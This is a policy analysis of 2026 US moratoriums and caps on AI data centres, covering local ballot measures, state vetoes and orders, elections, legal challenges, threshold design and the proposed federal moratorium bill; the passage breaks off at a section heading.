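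Opponents also choose where to petition, and weak campaigns drop out before election day. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petition forms lacked legal descriptions of the land. The council in Mason, Michigan, repealed the rule that petitioners were challenging, which cancelled the vote, but the mayor pointed out that the council could pass the same rule again at its next meeting. In Ohio, the proposed statewide ban on data centres above 25 MW needed 413,487 valid signatures by 1 July, a far harder task than qualifying a measure in one town.

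Harwood, North Dakota, a town of roughly 800 people, was the exception on 3 November. Its measure would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved any large industrial project. Voters rejected it by 325 to 105 (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). Michael Swartz needed 40 signatures to get it on the ballot and collected 91 in three days. But the mayor and the chamber of commerce campaigned against it, and Swartz told The Straits Times that the town's ballot wording would have made him vote no too.

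Applied Digital was already building a large data centre in Harwood. The measure wouldn't have applied to that project, but a councilman feared that the company might respond by trying to remove its land from the city, which would then lose the tax revenue. Mayor Blake Hankey disputes that the vote was simply a referendum on data centres, and he has a point, since the proposal also covered other industries.

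The industry won again on 1 December, when voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a $6.6 billion data centre that Serverfarm is building there (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Up to $50 billion of that is for equipment and improvements. The city would lease the project to the developer, which would make agreed payments in place of taxes. Residents had forced the vote with two petitions of 425 signatures each, but they could put only the financing on the ballot, not the data centre itself.

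Construction had started in both towns before the vote, and neither ballot was about whether to build. Voters may be more willing to side with a developer once construction is under way and the remaining question is how much the town will benefit. Two small towns are weak evidence for this, and more votes were due in December, including one on a moratorium in Hollis, Maine.

### The legislature and the governor

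Maine came close to having the first statewide moratorium. In April 2026 both chambers of its legislature passed LD 307 with bipartisan support. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it on 24 April. She said she agreed with a moratorium in principle but wanted an exemption for a data centre at a former paper mill in Jay. Legislators had rejected that exemption, according to Common Dreams' *Maine Gov. Mills Ripped for Veto of Landmark AI Data Center Moratorium*.

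The Jay project was a hard case for the bill's supporters. The mill had closed in 2023, and the developer promised more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. At 82 MW, the project was well above the bill's threshold, but it would use the mill's grid connection and less water than the mill had. *Gov. Mills Vetoes Maine Data Center Ban* (Mishler, 2026) reports that Governor Mills wrote that she would have signed the bill if it had included the exemption.

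Mills's case for a veto rested partly on strong local support for the project. Emails show that the developer solicited letters from local people to give her "cover" for a veto, according to *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover'* (O'Connor, 2026). The letters may still have been sincere. Local officials backed the project, and even Common Dreams, which sympathises with the bill's supporters, found little organised opposition in Jay.

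The bill's sponsor, Representative Melanie Sachs, said that earlier votes had fallen short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and the veto stood. Opponents of data centres got two smaller measures from Mills, who signed a separate law excluding data centres from the state's business development tax incentives and promised a council to study large sites. Sachs also pointed out that an ordinary bill introduced in 2027 could not take effect until that November, according to NEPM's *'Incredibly disappointed'* (2026). LD 307's pause would have ended that same month, so Maine lost the entire pause.

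On 4 June, both houses of New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act. Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign it. Instead, on 14 July she issued a narrower measure, Executive Order 62, the first statewide moratorium in the country. The New York columns below are based on a law firm's analysis on Mondaq.

| | Maine, LD 307 | New York, the legislature's bill | New York, Executive Order 62 |
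| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 20 MW | 20 MW | 50 MW |
| What stops | State and local permits | Data centre permits | Discretionary state environmental permits |
| For how long | Until November 2027 | One year | One year |
| What else it does | Creates a council to study data centres and recommend rules | Separate electricity customer class, energy-efficiency goals, benefits for host communities | State study of environmental effects, framework for local negotiations over benefits |
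| Result | Vetoed 24 April 2026 | Passed 4 June 2026, not signed | Signed 14 July 2026 |

The order's higher threshold exempts many projects. An average US data centre draws about 40 MW, so the bill would have stopped a typical new one, but the order doesn't. Under the order, towns can still grant zoning approval, and a project that needs no discretionary environmental permit from the state can go ahead.

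Hochul's order preserved more of the bill's pause than of its lasting provisions. The bill would have required utilities to treat large data centres as a separate class of customer, which regulators could use to keep the cost of serving them off household bills. The order mentions concern for ratepayers, but the law firm's description of it includes no such requirement and no efficiency goals. Instead of the bill's benefits for host communities, the order calls for a framework to guide each town in bargaining with developers over matters such as local hiring, childcare and direct payments.

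The law firm speculates that Hochul may have doubted whether the complaints were well founded, or been unsure which kind of rule would best address them. Whatever her motives, her legal position explains some of the difference. A governor can tell state agencies how to use the discretion they already have, but generally needs the legislature to create new duties for private companies. By acting through an order, Hochul kept control of the terms but limited herself mostly to what her agencies could already do.

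Two other governors have acted through agencies. In Oregon, Tina Kotek, who had already banned projects involving state land, asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits. DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls the result a de facto moratorium. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, paused grid approvals for new data centres in August, when he was facing an opponent who had made an issue of data centres.

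### Elections

That opponent was Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who went on to beat Abbott in November. By late July she had called on him to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions, according to Ruddock. Abbott paused grid approvals within weeks. The timing is consistent with Abbott trying to neutralise an awkward issue, but the state also had practical reasons to pause, since its grid was strained and it had a long queue of large customers.

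In Ohio's Senate race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" in one advertisement and blamed him in another for the number in the state. Brown won by 50% to 45.1%. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans had favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

Neither win proves that data centres decided the race. Both candidates were Democrats in a year when Democrats won across the country, including in places where data centres weren't an issue. Keith Durkin, who directs a public policy institute at Ohio Northern University, told Fox 2 Detroit that it is difficult to show that data centres directly caused candidates' losses, because voters connect them with household bills, taxes and the cost of living.

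Survey researchers writing for Talking Points Memo make the best case that the issue helped Democrats. Among people who opposed data centres in their August survey, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres anyway, so the gap alone is weak evidence. But opposition was still associated with support for Democratic candidates after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. The survey was taken before the election and shows only an association, so some voters may have chosen a candidate first and then adopted that candidate's view of data centres.

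The city election in Independence comes closer to a before-and-after test, because the same two candidates for mayor faced each other twice. In the February primary, before the council approved the Nebius tax breaks, Bridget McCandless beat Kevin King by more than 17 percentage points. She then voted for the tax breaks as a council member, and in April King beat her by more than 20 points. Voters also removed Jared Fears, another council member who had voted for the tax breaks. A swing of about 37 points in two months is hard to explain without the data centre. But turnout may have differed, and the campaign's leaders said it had come to stand for wider frustration with the city's secrecy.

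Voters punished the council for how it made the decision, but the election didn't stop the project. King had signed the petition for a referendum, but he also came out in favour of the data centre, and he now says his job is to hold Nebius to its contract. Only one of the council's new members was fully opposed to it.

An election can produce a rule only if the winner holds the right office. As a senator, Brown can vote on federal bills, including the proposed national moratorium, but has no say over an Ohio zoning decision. Hinojosa, as a governor, will run a state's executive branch. Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia and Hannah Pingree in Maine also won governorships after calling for statewide pauses, and Pingree, who will succeed Mills, could be more receptive to a bill like LD 307. Democrats in Georgia also won control of the Public Service Commission for the first time since 1996. The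 five-member commission regulates electricity and can influence who pays for a data centre's power lines more directly than any senator can.

### Why officials choose a pause

Officials under public pressure often try to pause data centre construction. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found in August that in most states, at least one city or county had moved to do so.

A pause is quick to impose and easy to draft. Hochul issued her order, a complicated one by local standards, 40 days after the legislature passed its bill. A pause needs little more than a threshold, an end date and a list of the permits it covers. To write a permanent rule, officials have to decide how much noise a neighbour should tolerate, how to measure a site's water use and who pays for a new substation. Many towns don't have the information to answer those questions, or staff with the time to look for it.

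Voters also notice a moratorium more readily than a separate class of electricity customer, because it is easier to put in a slogan, even if the separate class would do more to lower their bills. *Scott's data center veto was a mistake* (James, 2026) criticises Vermont's governor for vetoing a bill to protect ratepayers from the costs of large data centres. A governor probably risks less by blocking such a bill than by blocking a moratorium that most voters have heard of.

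Finally, a pause lets a governor or mayor put off choosing between supporters who disagree. Environmental groups want fewer data centres, while construction unions want the work. An official who announces a one-year halt can tell the environmental groups that building has stopped and the unions that it will resume. The pause also gives the government bargaining power, because developers waiting for permits have a reason to offer better terms.

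Some officials use a pause to write better rules, while others mainly hope the anger will fade. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes over AI systems and listed partial concession and delay together as one of six ways institutions respond to pressure. They advise campaigners to treat the period after an early victory as a separate stage that needs its own pressure. The law firm on Mondaq similarly warns developers that the conditions officials adopt during a pause may matter more to a project than the pause itself.

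### How opponents of restrictions fight back

Most state moratorium bills have failed or stalled. Legislators in at least 11 states introduced one in their 2026 sessions, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). The states range from Vermont, whose moratorium would have lasted until July 2030, to Oklahoma and South Carolina. A South Dakota committee shelved its bill. In Michigan, Governor Gretchen Whitmer, a Democrat, said she opposed any effort to block data centres. Legislative sessions are short, and a bill still in committee when the session ends usually has to start again.

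A local pause can also fail on procedure. In Pulaski County, Arkansas, officials announced in May that a one-year moratorium had passed with the ten votes it needed as an emergency measure. The county clerk then found that only eight members had voted for it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Arkansas County's Data Center Moratorium Failed Over Vote Miscount* (2026). Its supporters had already made the kind of compromise that Maine's legislators refused. They had exempted a planned site near Wrightsville, which would start at 150 MW and could grow to 1 GW, because its developer had already spent so much on it.

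In Texas, legal pressure has blocked one county moratorium on data centres and undone another. Texas counties, unlike cities, generally have no zoning power. When commissioners in Hood County considered a moratorium, a state senator wrote that they had no authority to adopt one and threatened legal action, and they voted it down. Hill County became the first county in the state to adopt a moratorium. A developer sued in federal court for $100 million, and the commissioners unanimously repealed the moratorium two weeks after adopting it. The risk of such a large judgment may sway a small county more than any legal opinion. The developer later dropped the case in return for $100,000 in legal fees.

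In Granbury, the main town in Hood County, city leaders annexed 2,200 acres and received plans for a data centre there called Project Patriot. Residents who accused them of secrecy collected more than 1,300 signatures, equal to 15% of the town's registered voters, to force a recall election. Three of the leaders sued the city to stop it, alleging fraud in the petition. On 2 December a judge allowed the recall to proceed, according to Fox 4's *Granbury recall election to proceed after city leaders' lawsuit dismiss, judge rules* (2026). The mayor and his deputy face a vote in May 2027. Skip Overdier, the third plaintiff, has already lost his council seat.

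The industry's election spending achieved little. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, belongs to a network that spent millions on races from South Carolina to Arizona. An affiliate spent heavily in Ohio. Ruddock judges that the network had little to show for it the morning after the elections. A national fund has trouble reaching the places where many of the rules originate. Aton notes that companies now have to lobby hundreds of local governments, each with its own rules and angry residents.

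The companies have since found better-placed allies in trade unions. OpenAI, the investment firms SoftBank and Blackstone, and the data centre company QTS have joined seven unions, including those of electricians, plumbers and ironworkers, in the American Infrastructure Alliance, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*. The alliance aims to win public support, prevent moratoriums and set its own guardrails for development in 2027. It will start in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina. Democrats have just won the governorships of the first three after campaigning for tougher oversight, and a Democratic governor will find it harder to dismiss the electricians' union than a technology company.

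Kenneth Cooper, president of the electricians' union, says that blanket bans would threaten good middle-class jobs. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch replies that few of the jobs last, and puts the number of permanent data centre workers nationwide at 23,000 in 2024. The Virginia trade group counts 17,900 operating jobs in that state alone, so the two figures probably cover different kinds of work. Neither figure resolves the unions' concern, because their members mostly build data centres and then move on to the next site.

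On 5 November, two days after the election, OpenAI also said it would pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure its sites need, and asked lawmakers to set rules for responsible investment.

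## What makes a local or state restriction well or badly designed?

A town can vote overwhelmingly for a restriction that a court then suspends, or that bans an ordinary company's servers but not the data centre campus that angered people. Seven tests help to separate well-designed restrictions from badly designed ones. They don't assume that data centres are good or bad for a town, because even someone who wants none at all needs a rule that covers the right buildings and survives a lawsuit.

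1. Does the restricted thing cause the named harm? A moratorium text from the City of Savannah, Georgia, names heavy water use, strain on the grid and constant noise from cooling equipment. Most rules limit megawatts or floor area instead, because those are easier to count. Megawatts are a fair guide to strain on the grid but a poor one to the noise at a neighbour's window.

2. Does the threshold catch the intended sites? If it is too low, it bans buildings that nobody minds. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) describes definitions so broad that they include small server rooms in local businesses. If it is too high or loosely worded, a developer can slip under it.

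3. Is there an end date or an exit condition? A deadline pushes officials to finish their work, and judges are more tolerant of a halt that ends. A permanent rule can have an exit instead. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a citywide vote on any development that covers at least 50 acres, draws more than 20 MW at peak or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). A developer who persuades the residents can still build.

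4. Does the rule require work during the pause? Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a moratorium works only if officials spend the time gathering data, increasing transparency and getting legislators, companies and residents to cooperate. Leavenworth County, Kansas, let a 90-day moratorium expire in August while about 100 residents were still demanding more scrutiny of the regulations, KCUR (2026) reports. Minneapolis set itself two tasks for its six-month pause: updating its zoning rules and publishing a report on environmental effects, permits and utilities (Daily Planet DC (2026)).

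5. Does the body have legal authority, and does the rule deal with pending projects? A rule that a court strikes down protects nobody and may cost the town money. Developers with half-finished applications are the likeliest to sue, so the text should say what happens to them. Tulsa exempted one proposed data centre, Project Anthem, from its nine-month moratorium, according to OK Energy Today's *Tulsa adopts moratorium on new data centers* (2026).

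6. Does the harm return from next door? A town's authority stops at its boundary, but exhaust fumes and the cost of new power lines don't. If a developer builds just outside, the town may keep much of the nuisance while losing the tax revenue and any power to set conditions.

7. Can officials revise the rule on evidence? Figures for water use at individual sites are scarce, and cooling technology changes quickly. A rule written on today's guesses will probably need correcting. But a council that can correct a rule can also gut it, so many campaigners deliberately put theirs out of the council's reach.

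### Five rules compared

Seven Ohio cities adopted a cap of 25 MW on 3 November: Trenton, Piqua, Conneaut, Pataskala, Sunbury, Defiance and Oregon. Support ranged from 61% to 80%. Piqua's measure is a cap, although some tallies list it as a complete ban. Urbana's measure is also a cap, but at 7.5 MW. Granville banned all data centres, with 82% of the vote.

The Kansas petitions generally set both power and water limits, according to Techstrong IT (2026), and one campaigner shared his wording with other towns. The New Republic mentions only a water limit in the ten-year ban that voters adopted in November. Banks (2026), in *City Response to Citizen-Led Petition*, quotes Edgerton's version, which would prohibit any data centre with a peak load above 10 MW or a daily water draw above 100,000 gallons. For ten years the city council couldn't amend or repeal it, though voters could. Edgerton votes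 on it in the spring, according to KSHB's *Edgerton, Kansas voters to decide on 10-year data center ban* (2026).

In October, the Memphis city council tied 6–6 on an 18-month moratorium, which defeated it. West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review* reports that the council then voted 7–5 for a 135-day pause. Two council members had introduced the shorter version at the last minute. State Representative Justin Pearson complained that nobody had read it, according to Mother Jones' *Memphis wants to be the “Digital Delta.” Its residents want to breathe* (2026).

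The last row of the table covers New York's Executive Order 62, which Governor Hochul issued in place of a broader bill. The table's entries are judgements, and some are close calls.

| Rule | Aimed at the harm? | Catches the right sites? | Ends? | Requires work? | Legally secure? | Covers next door? | Who can revise it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ohio 25 MW cap (Piqua) | Partly | Mostly, unless developers split sites | No | No | Unclear for pending projects | No | Voters |
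| Kansas ten-year ban (Edgerton text) | Partly | Too many | After ten years | No | Disputed in court | No | Voters; the council after ten years |
| Memphis pause | Partly | Matters little over 135 days | After 135 days | Loosely | Probably | No | Council |
| Outright ban (Granville, Ohio) | Partly | Far too many | No | No | Doubtful | No | Voters |
| New York Executive Order 62 | Mostly | Mostly | Within a year | Yes | Probably | Within the state | Governor |

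New York's order does best, mainly because a state has powers that a town lacks. The order halts environmental permits, which are the state's direct means of controlling pollution. It also requires the Department of Public Service to evaluate the effects on energy demand, water and air, according to Mondaq, and the Department of Environmental Conservation to identify possible new rules, according to Brookings. The order does least about electricity bills, and developers can still avoid it by building in Pennsylvania or New Jersey.

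A council can have the power to pause data centre development but not to fix residents' main complaint, as in Memphis. Many residents there object to the gas turbines that power SpaceXAI's Colossus site. Councilwoman Rhonda Logan told her colleagues that the council could control only land use, and that Elon Musk had been able to build because the site was already zoned industrial. Reviewing the zoning could prevent a repeat, but it won't reduce the exhaust from turbines already running. The company also put the turbines for Colossus 2 across the state line in Mississippi, outside the council's jurisdiction.

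The two Ohio rules and the Kansas one share the weakness of being hard to revise. Sunbury's prohibition, for instance, is now a section of the city charter, the local equivalent of a constitution. Residents put it there by petition and a public vote (1808Delaware, 2026). Changing it takes another vote, so the council can't correct the 25 MW figure itself if it turns out to be wrong.

### How much is 25 megawatts?

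Campaigners chose thresholds of 20 to 25 MW because they roughly match the public's idea of a normal data centre and exclude hyperscale campuses, according to the National Law Review (2026). It also reports criticisms that the thresholds have no clear technical basis, are hard to measure, may fall below the size at which utilities start treating a customer as a large load, and rely on outdated figures for the average site.

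A 25 MW cap allows an ordinary company's own data centre but excludes the average US one, at about 40 MW. If residents are worried about their bills, it makes sense for a restriction to start at the size where utilities begin treating a customer differently (federal regulators use 50 MW). That threshold is irrelevant to complaints about noise.

To see what the cap means for AI, it helps to convert megawatts into chips. Nvidia rates a server containing eight of its H100 chips at up to 10.2 kilowatts (kW). That is about 1.3 kW per chip, including each chip's share of the server's memory, processors and fans. Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50%, which brings the total to between 1.5 and 1.9 kW. A range of 1.5 to 2 kW is therefore reasonable for this generation of chips, and the calculation is a simple division:

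25,000 kW ÷ 2 kW = 12,500 chips

25,000 kW ÷ 1.5 kW = about 16,700 chips

| Threshold | Where | AI chips it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7.5 MW | Urbana, Ohio | 3,750–5,000 |
| 10 MW | Edgerton, Kansas (proposed) | 5,000–6,700 |
| 25 MW | Seven Ohio cities | 12,500–16,700 |
| 50 MW | New York's order | 25,000–33,300 |

Later chips need more power. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips draws roughly 120 kW, or about 1.7 kW per chip before cooling. With the same overheads, 25 MW can power only 10,000 to 12,500 of them. But each one does more than twice as much arithmetic as an H100, so the computing capacity allowed under a fixed power cap still rises with the newer chips.

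A 25 MW cap also doesn't keep AI out of a town. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model at the time, on up to 16,000 H100 GPUs, which is close to the number a 25 MW site can hold. Such a site could also run finished models for many users, though it couldn't match the largest training sites of 2026, since Colossus 2 has nearly 40 times the power. The cap probably gave residents what they wanted if they voted for it to avoid a giant campus, but it didn't do so if they wanted to keep out AI.

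The text also has to define what counts towards the limit. If the 25 MW limit covered only the computers and not the cooling, it would allow about 19,600 H100s. Piqua's amendment refers to peak power demand, which presumably includes everything on the site. A moratorium text from Little Rock, Arkansas, has a bigger gap, because one of its tests for a hyperscale data centre is whether the site draws more than 75 MW from the grid. A developer with its own gas turbines could draw much less than that and pollute the neighbourhood more. Little Rock's separate limit of 250,000 square feet would still cover many such sites.

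### Splitting a site to stay under the cap

Suppose a developer wants to build a 100 MW campus in a city that bans any data centre above 25 MW. The developer divides the land into four parcels, sets up a company for each and builds four 24.9 MW data centres. Together they draw 99.6 MW and hold roughly 50,000 to 66,000 chips, and the developer can link the buildings with fibre-optic cable so that they work on the same calculation. The neighbours get almost exactly the same noise, traffic and power lines as they would from a single site.

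Splitting the project may require the developer to duplicate substations and apply four times. The city could also argue that the four buildings are one data centre. Piqua's definition would help its case because it includes "infrastructure" and associated components as well as buildings, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026). A court would have to decide, but better wording would avoid the dispute.

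According to Ballotpedia's *Ohio Prohibition of Data Center Construction Amendment (2026)*, the constitutional amendment that campaigners have proposed in Ohio refers to "aggregate power demand". The word "aggregate" helps, but the text still has to specify which buildings to add together. Little Rock treats any data centre with more than one main building on a single parcel, under common ownership or control, as hyperscale. That rule covers two small buildings on one plot, but a developer could avoid it by dividing the plot first. A tighter clause would add up all nearby buildings that share an owner, operator or grid connection, including those built in later phases.

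An order from Metro Nashville set thresholds for floor area and power (5 MW) but also covered any project that planners judged to have substantial effects. That discretion makes it much harder for developers to avoid the order by splitting a project into smaller ones. It also makes the outcome less predictable, and a developer might challenge such a clause as too vague.

Some supporters of caps would welcome splitting a project between towns. About 72% of voters in Ottawa, Kansas, approved a ten-year ban on data centres above 25 MW. Jessica Christopher, who wrote the ban, suggested putting 25 MW each in Ottawa, Osawatomie and Paola so that no single city carries the whole burden, according to KSHB's *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban*. Each town would have less noise and use less water than a single host would. The three sites would still draw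 75 MW in total, so the plan would do little for customers' bills if the towns share a utility.

### What the Kansas water limit adds

Slides from Barber County, Kansas, compare cooling methods for a 100 MW data centre. Evaporative cooling uses 1 million to 3 million gallons of water a day, air cooling uses about 12,000 gallons, and systems that pipe liquid directly to the chips use almost none. At those rates, an evaporatively cooled site would exceed a limit of 100,000 gallons a day at between 3 and 10 MW, while an air-cooled site wouldn't reach it until it passed 800 MW.

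On its own, the water limit would prohibit a small data centre that uses a lot of water and allow an enormous one that uses very little. That is reasonable if water is the only concern. But the Edgerton text also bans every data centre above 10 MW, so the water limit affects only small sites with evaporative cooling. The developer of a larger site gains nothing by saving water, because an 11 MW site that uses almost none is just as illegal as one that uses 300,000 gallons a day.

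A smaller problem with the wording is that the electrical limit refers to peak load, but it is unclear whether the water limit applies to any single day or to an average. Evaporative systems use the most water in hot weather, so a site could average less than 100,000 gallons a day and still exceed that amount on hot days in July.

### What the courts ask

A restriction first needs legal authority. A local government has only the powers that its state gives it, and while some states expressly allow moratoria, others leave local governments to rely on their general powers. The council also has to use the right procedure. Legal 500 notes that many courts won't let a council suspend an ordinance by passing a resolution, which is a less formal kind of decision. Emergency measures may also need specific evidence. In Imperial County, California, the developer of what would be the state's largest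 data centre argues that an emergency halt requires a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare, and that local opposition doesn't meet that standard.

Defining a restriction in megawatts can open it to the objection that the city lacks authority. In Eagan, Minnesota, a developer argues that the city had no authority to pause large electrical connections, because the state's utility commission regulates electricity demand. A city has a stronger legal case if it regulates land use and refers to megawatts only to define which buildings the rule covers.

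In Kansas, the dispute is over what voters may decide. State law lets residents propose "legislative" ordinances, which set policy, but not "administrative" ones, which carry out existing policy. A lawyer advising Ottawa's commissioners said the proposed ban was mostly administrative because it interfered with the city's existing zoning code, according to KSHB's *Can Kansas voters block data centers?*. A Butler County judge reached the opposite conclusion about a similar petition in El Dorado. In September, another judge put Ottawa's measure on the ballot before settling the question, partly to save the cost of a special election, as KSHB's *Franklin County judge rules data center question will go on Ottawa's November* (2026) reports. A court could therefore still have thrown out the measure that voters were deciding on.

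A permanent ban can also be challenged as exclusionary zoning, which means using zoning to keep a lawful activity out of a community altogether. Legal 500 says that an absolute ban on data centres would "almost certainly be doomed to failure" for this reason. That may be too strong as a national rule, because in many states the doctrine mainly concerns housing. But Pennsylvania's courts require each municipality to make room somewhere for every lawful use, and Michigan's zoning law forbids a total prohibition where there is a demonstrated need for the use. A cap is safer than a ban because the city can show that it still allows data centres.

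Vested rights protect developers from new restrictions on projects already under way. States differ on when the protection begins. In some, a developer who owns the land and has a permit isn't protected until physical work has started. That is awkward for data centre developers, who spend heavily on land, engineering and power agreements long before construction starts.

Blocking a project that has already been proposed can be expensive. In Urbana, Thor Equities proposed a 460,000-square-foot data centre, and the city then changed its zoning code and adopted a moratorium, which together made the project ineligible. The company sued in June. WYSO reports that the city, which has about 11,000 residents, could be liable for more than $100 million, or about $9,000 per resident. Thor has offered to pay the city $50 million if it allows the project, and by early November the council had postponed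 its vote on the offer three times. It is unclear how the new 7.5 MW cap affects the case. Piqua also doesn't know whether its cap applies to the $1 billion data centre already under way there for Meta.

The last legal test is whether the government owes compensation. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires governments to pay for private property they take for public use, and a regulation can count as a taking if it restricts the use of property severely enough. The leading case on temporary halts is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2002. A planning agency had stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it planned how to protect the lake. Landowners argued that a complete halt was automatically a taking for as long as it lasted. The court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that judges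 must weigh the facts of each case, including the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing and the nature of the government's action.

The decision favours governments that impose moratoriums, but the court suggested that one lasting more than a year might deserve special scepticism. Legal 500 likewise says that a reasonable moratorium usually lasts no more than about 12 months. Memphis's 135-day moratorium looks safe, while the 18 months that its council rejected would have been easier to challenge. A cap or ban on data centres also has some protection against legal challenges, because the owner can usually still build a warehouse or factory on the land. A developer has a stronger claim after spending money in reliance on the old rules.

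Developers have tested several of these arguments in 2026. The table uses reports by Mondaq, Legal 500, WYSO and West Kentucky Star, together with NewsChannel 5's *Nashville data center moratorium ends as Metro Council advances new regulation*.

| Place | The developer's case | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hill County, Texas | Counties generally lack zoning power | County repealed the moratorium after two weeks and adopted a development checklist |
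| Chatham County, North Carolina | A county permit had confirmed its right to build | The developer sued to invalidate the moratorium |
| Imperial County, California | No immediate threat justified an emergency halt | In July the court pressed the county to identify "irreparable harm" |
| Eagan, Minnesota | Only the state may regulate electricity demand | The developer sued in June |
| Urbana, Ohio | The city changed its rules after the company submitted its plan | The council has postponed a vote on a settlement |
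| Nashville, Tennessee | The pause halted a project near the city's zoo | A federal judge dismissed the suit, and the developer plans to amend it |

Mondaq suggests that hastily adopted pauses may be legally vulnerable. Hill County's experience supports that view, but the county was unusual in lacking zoning power, which most places that adopt moratoria have. The Nashville ruling is evidence against it. Few courts have ruled definitively yet, so towns' lawyers mostly rely on older cases about other kinds of building.

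Nashville also came closest to using a pause the way supporters of pauses say it should be used. During the six-month pause, the Metro Council passed rules on the size and location of data centres, their distance from schools and parks, and their effects on air, water and the grid. The pause then expired in December. The remaining disagreements are narrower than the one the city started with. The Sierra Club and other groups want the pause extended because they think enforcement and monitoring are still too weak, and the developer near the zoo disputes whether the new rules apply to its project.

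### The case for blunt rules

Most local restrictions look amateurish when judged only by the seven tests, but their defenders reasonably reply that a small council, short of staff and information, can't do what a state agency does. According to the Barber County slides, communities are discovering that they have no master plan for development, but they still want a say in how a data centre arrives.

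Simple rules also suit governments that have little capacity for enforcement. An official can apply a 25 MW cap by checking how much power the developer has requested from the utility. Enforcing a noise limit properly takes equipment, someone trained to use it and the will to fine a large taxpayer. A crude rule can protect residents better than a refined one that officials don't enforce. Megawatt caps are easier to measure than most alternatives, although critics are right that future demand is hard to measure.

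The strongest argument for a pause is timing. A council that pauses too soon loses some months and perhaps a project, but if it approves a project before writing any rules, the developer may acquire a vested right that prevents the council from applying better rules to that site later. Trini Pehlivanoglu, a council member in Lansing, Michigan, said she would rather not "build the plane while I'm flying it", according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026). Lansing planned to use the six months to write regulations and agree on a definition of a data centre. Quintin Koger Kidd, who led a campaign in Wilmington, Ohio, to reverse the rezoning of more than 500 acres, compared the referendums there to a tourniquet on a bleeding wound.

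This argument supports a pause much better than a permanent rule. WKNO's *TN Politics* (2026) reports that some Memphis council members wanted to write the regulations at once without any moratorium, and others feared that the revenue would go elsewhere. A short halt with a list of tasks addresses the first group's objection fairly well, because it gives the council time to write the rules before anyone can build under the old ones. A ten-year ban doesn't, because it lasts far longer than a council needs to write rules such as a noise ordinance.

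Campaigners who want a long lock have a different reason, which is distrust of local officials. Piqua's commissioners approved Meta's project by an emergency vote that skipped the usual three readings. Paul Simmons, a commissioner who voted against the project, says residents who spoke at the podium were ignored and mocked. Ottawa's commissioners took no action on a petition with enough valid signatures until residents sued. People who have been through that are unlikely to accept a rule that the same officials can repeal. In Piqua, though, voters also recalled three commissioners on the same day, which removes some of the need to restrict their successors.

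Shared drafting can make up for some of the missing staff. In Ohio, a statewide coalition that included lawyers helped more than a dozen communities write their measures, and the Kansas petitions spread in a similar way. A town that borrows a text gets better legal work than it could afford alone, but it also gets a threshold chosen for another place and any loopholes in the wording. The Ohio coalition plans to take its charter amendments to more communities in the state, so it still has time to add a clause on split sites.

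## What would the federal moratorium bill do?

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would impose a nationwide moratorium, whereas town and state restrictions apply only within their own borders. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the bill on 25 March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a House version with nine co-sponsors on 24 June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The operative sections of the two versions match.

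Most local rules are about water, noise and electricity, but this bill opens with the dangers of AI itself. Its findings include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out", AI company heads' predictions of mass job losses, and the 2023 open letter whose signatories asked laboratories to pause training of the most powerful models for at least six months. The bill would halt data centre construction but not model training.

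### What would stop

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban all building and upgrading of AI data centres from the day it became law, even by developers that already hold permits. Microsoft, for example, would have to halt any unfinished work on its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. Data centres already in operation could keep running, and their owners could keep training models in them.

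The bill doesn't define "upgrading", so it is unclear how tightly it would limit growth in computing capacity. If the word means enlarging a building or its power supply, companies could still replace old chips with new ones that do more computation with the same electricity. If it also covers new equipment, capacity could hardly grow. The text partly supports this stricter reading, because it counts server racks as part of the data centre.

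The bill is also vague about enforcement. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites, demand written answers and make future permits conditional on compliance. But the bill sets no fine or other penalty for a company that builds anyway. The government could presumably ask a court to order the company to stop.

The Secretary would also have to publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, with figures for electricity, water, emissions, noise, wages and jobs, and details of its deals with utilities and governments. Towns have trouble getting this information today. Each report must also certify that the site has used no public subsidy. This looks like a drafting mistake, because it is impossible for any site that has already had a state tax exemption.

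### Which data centres the bill covers

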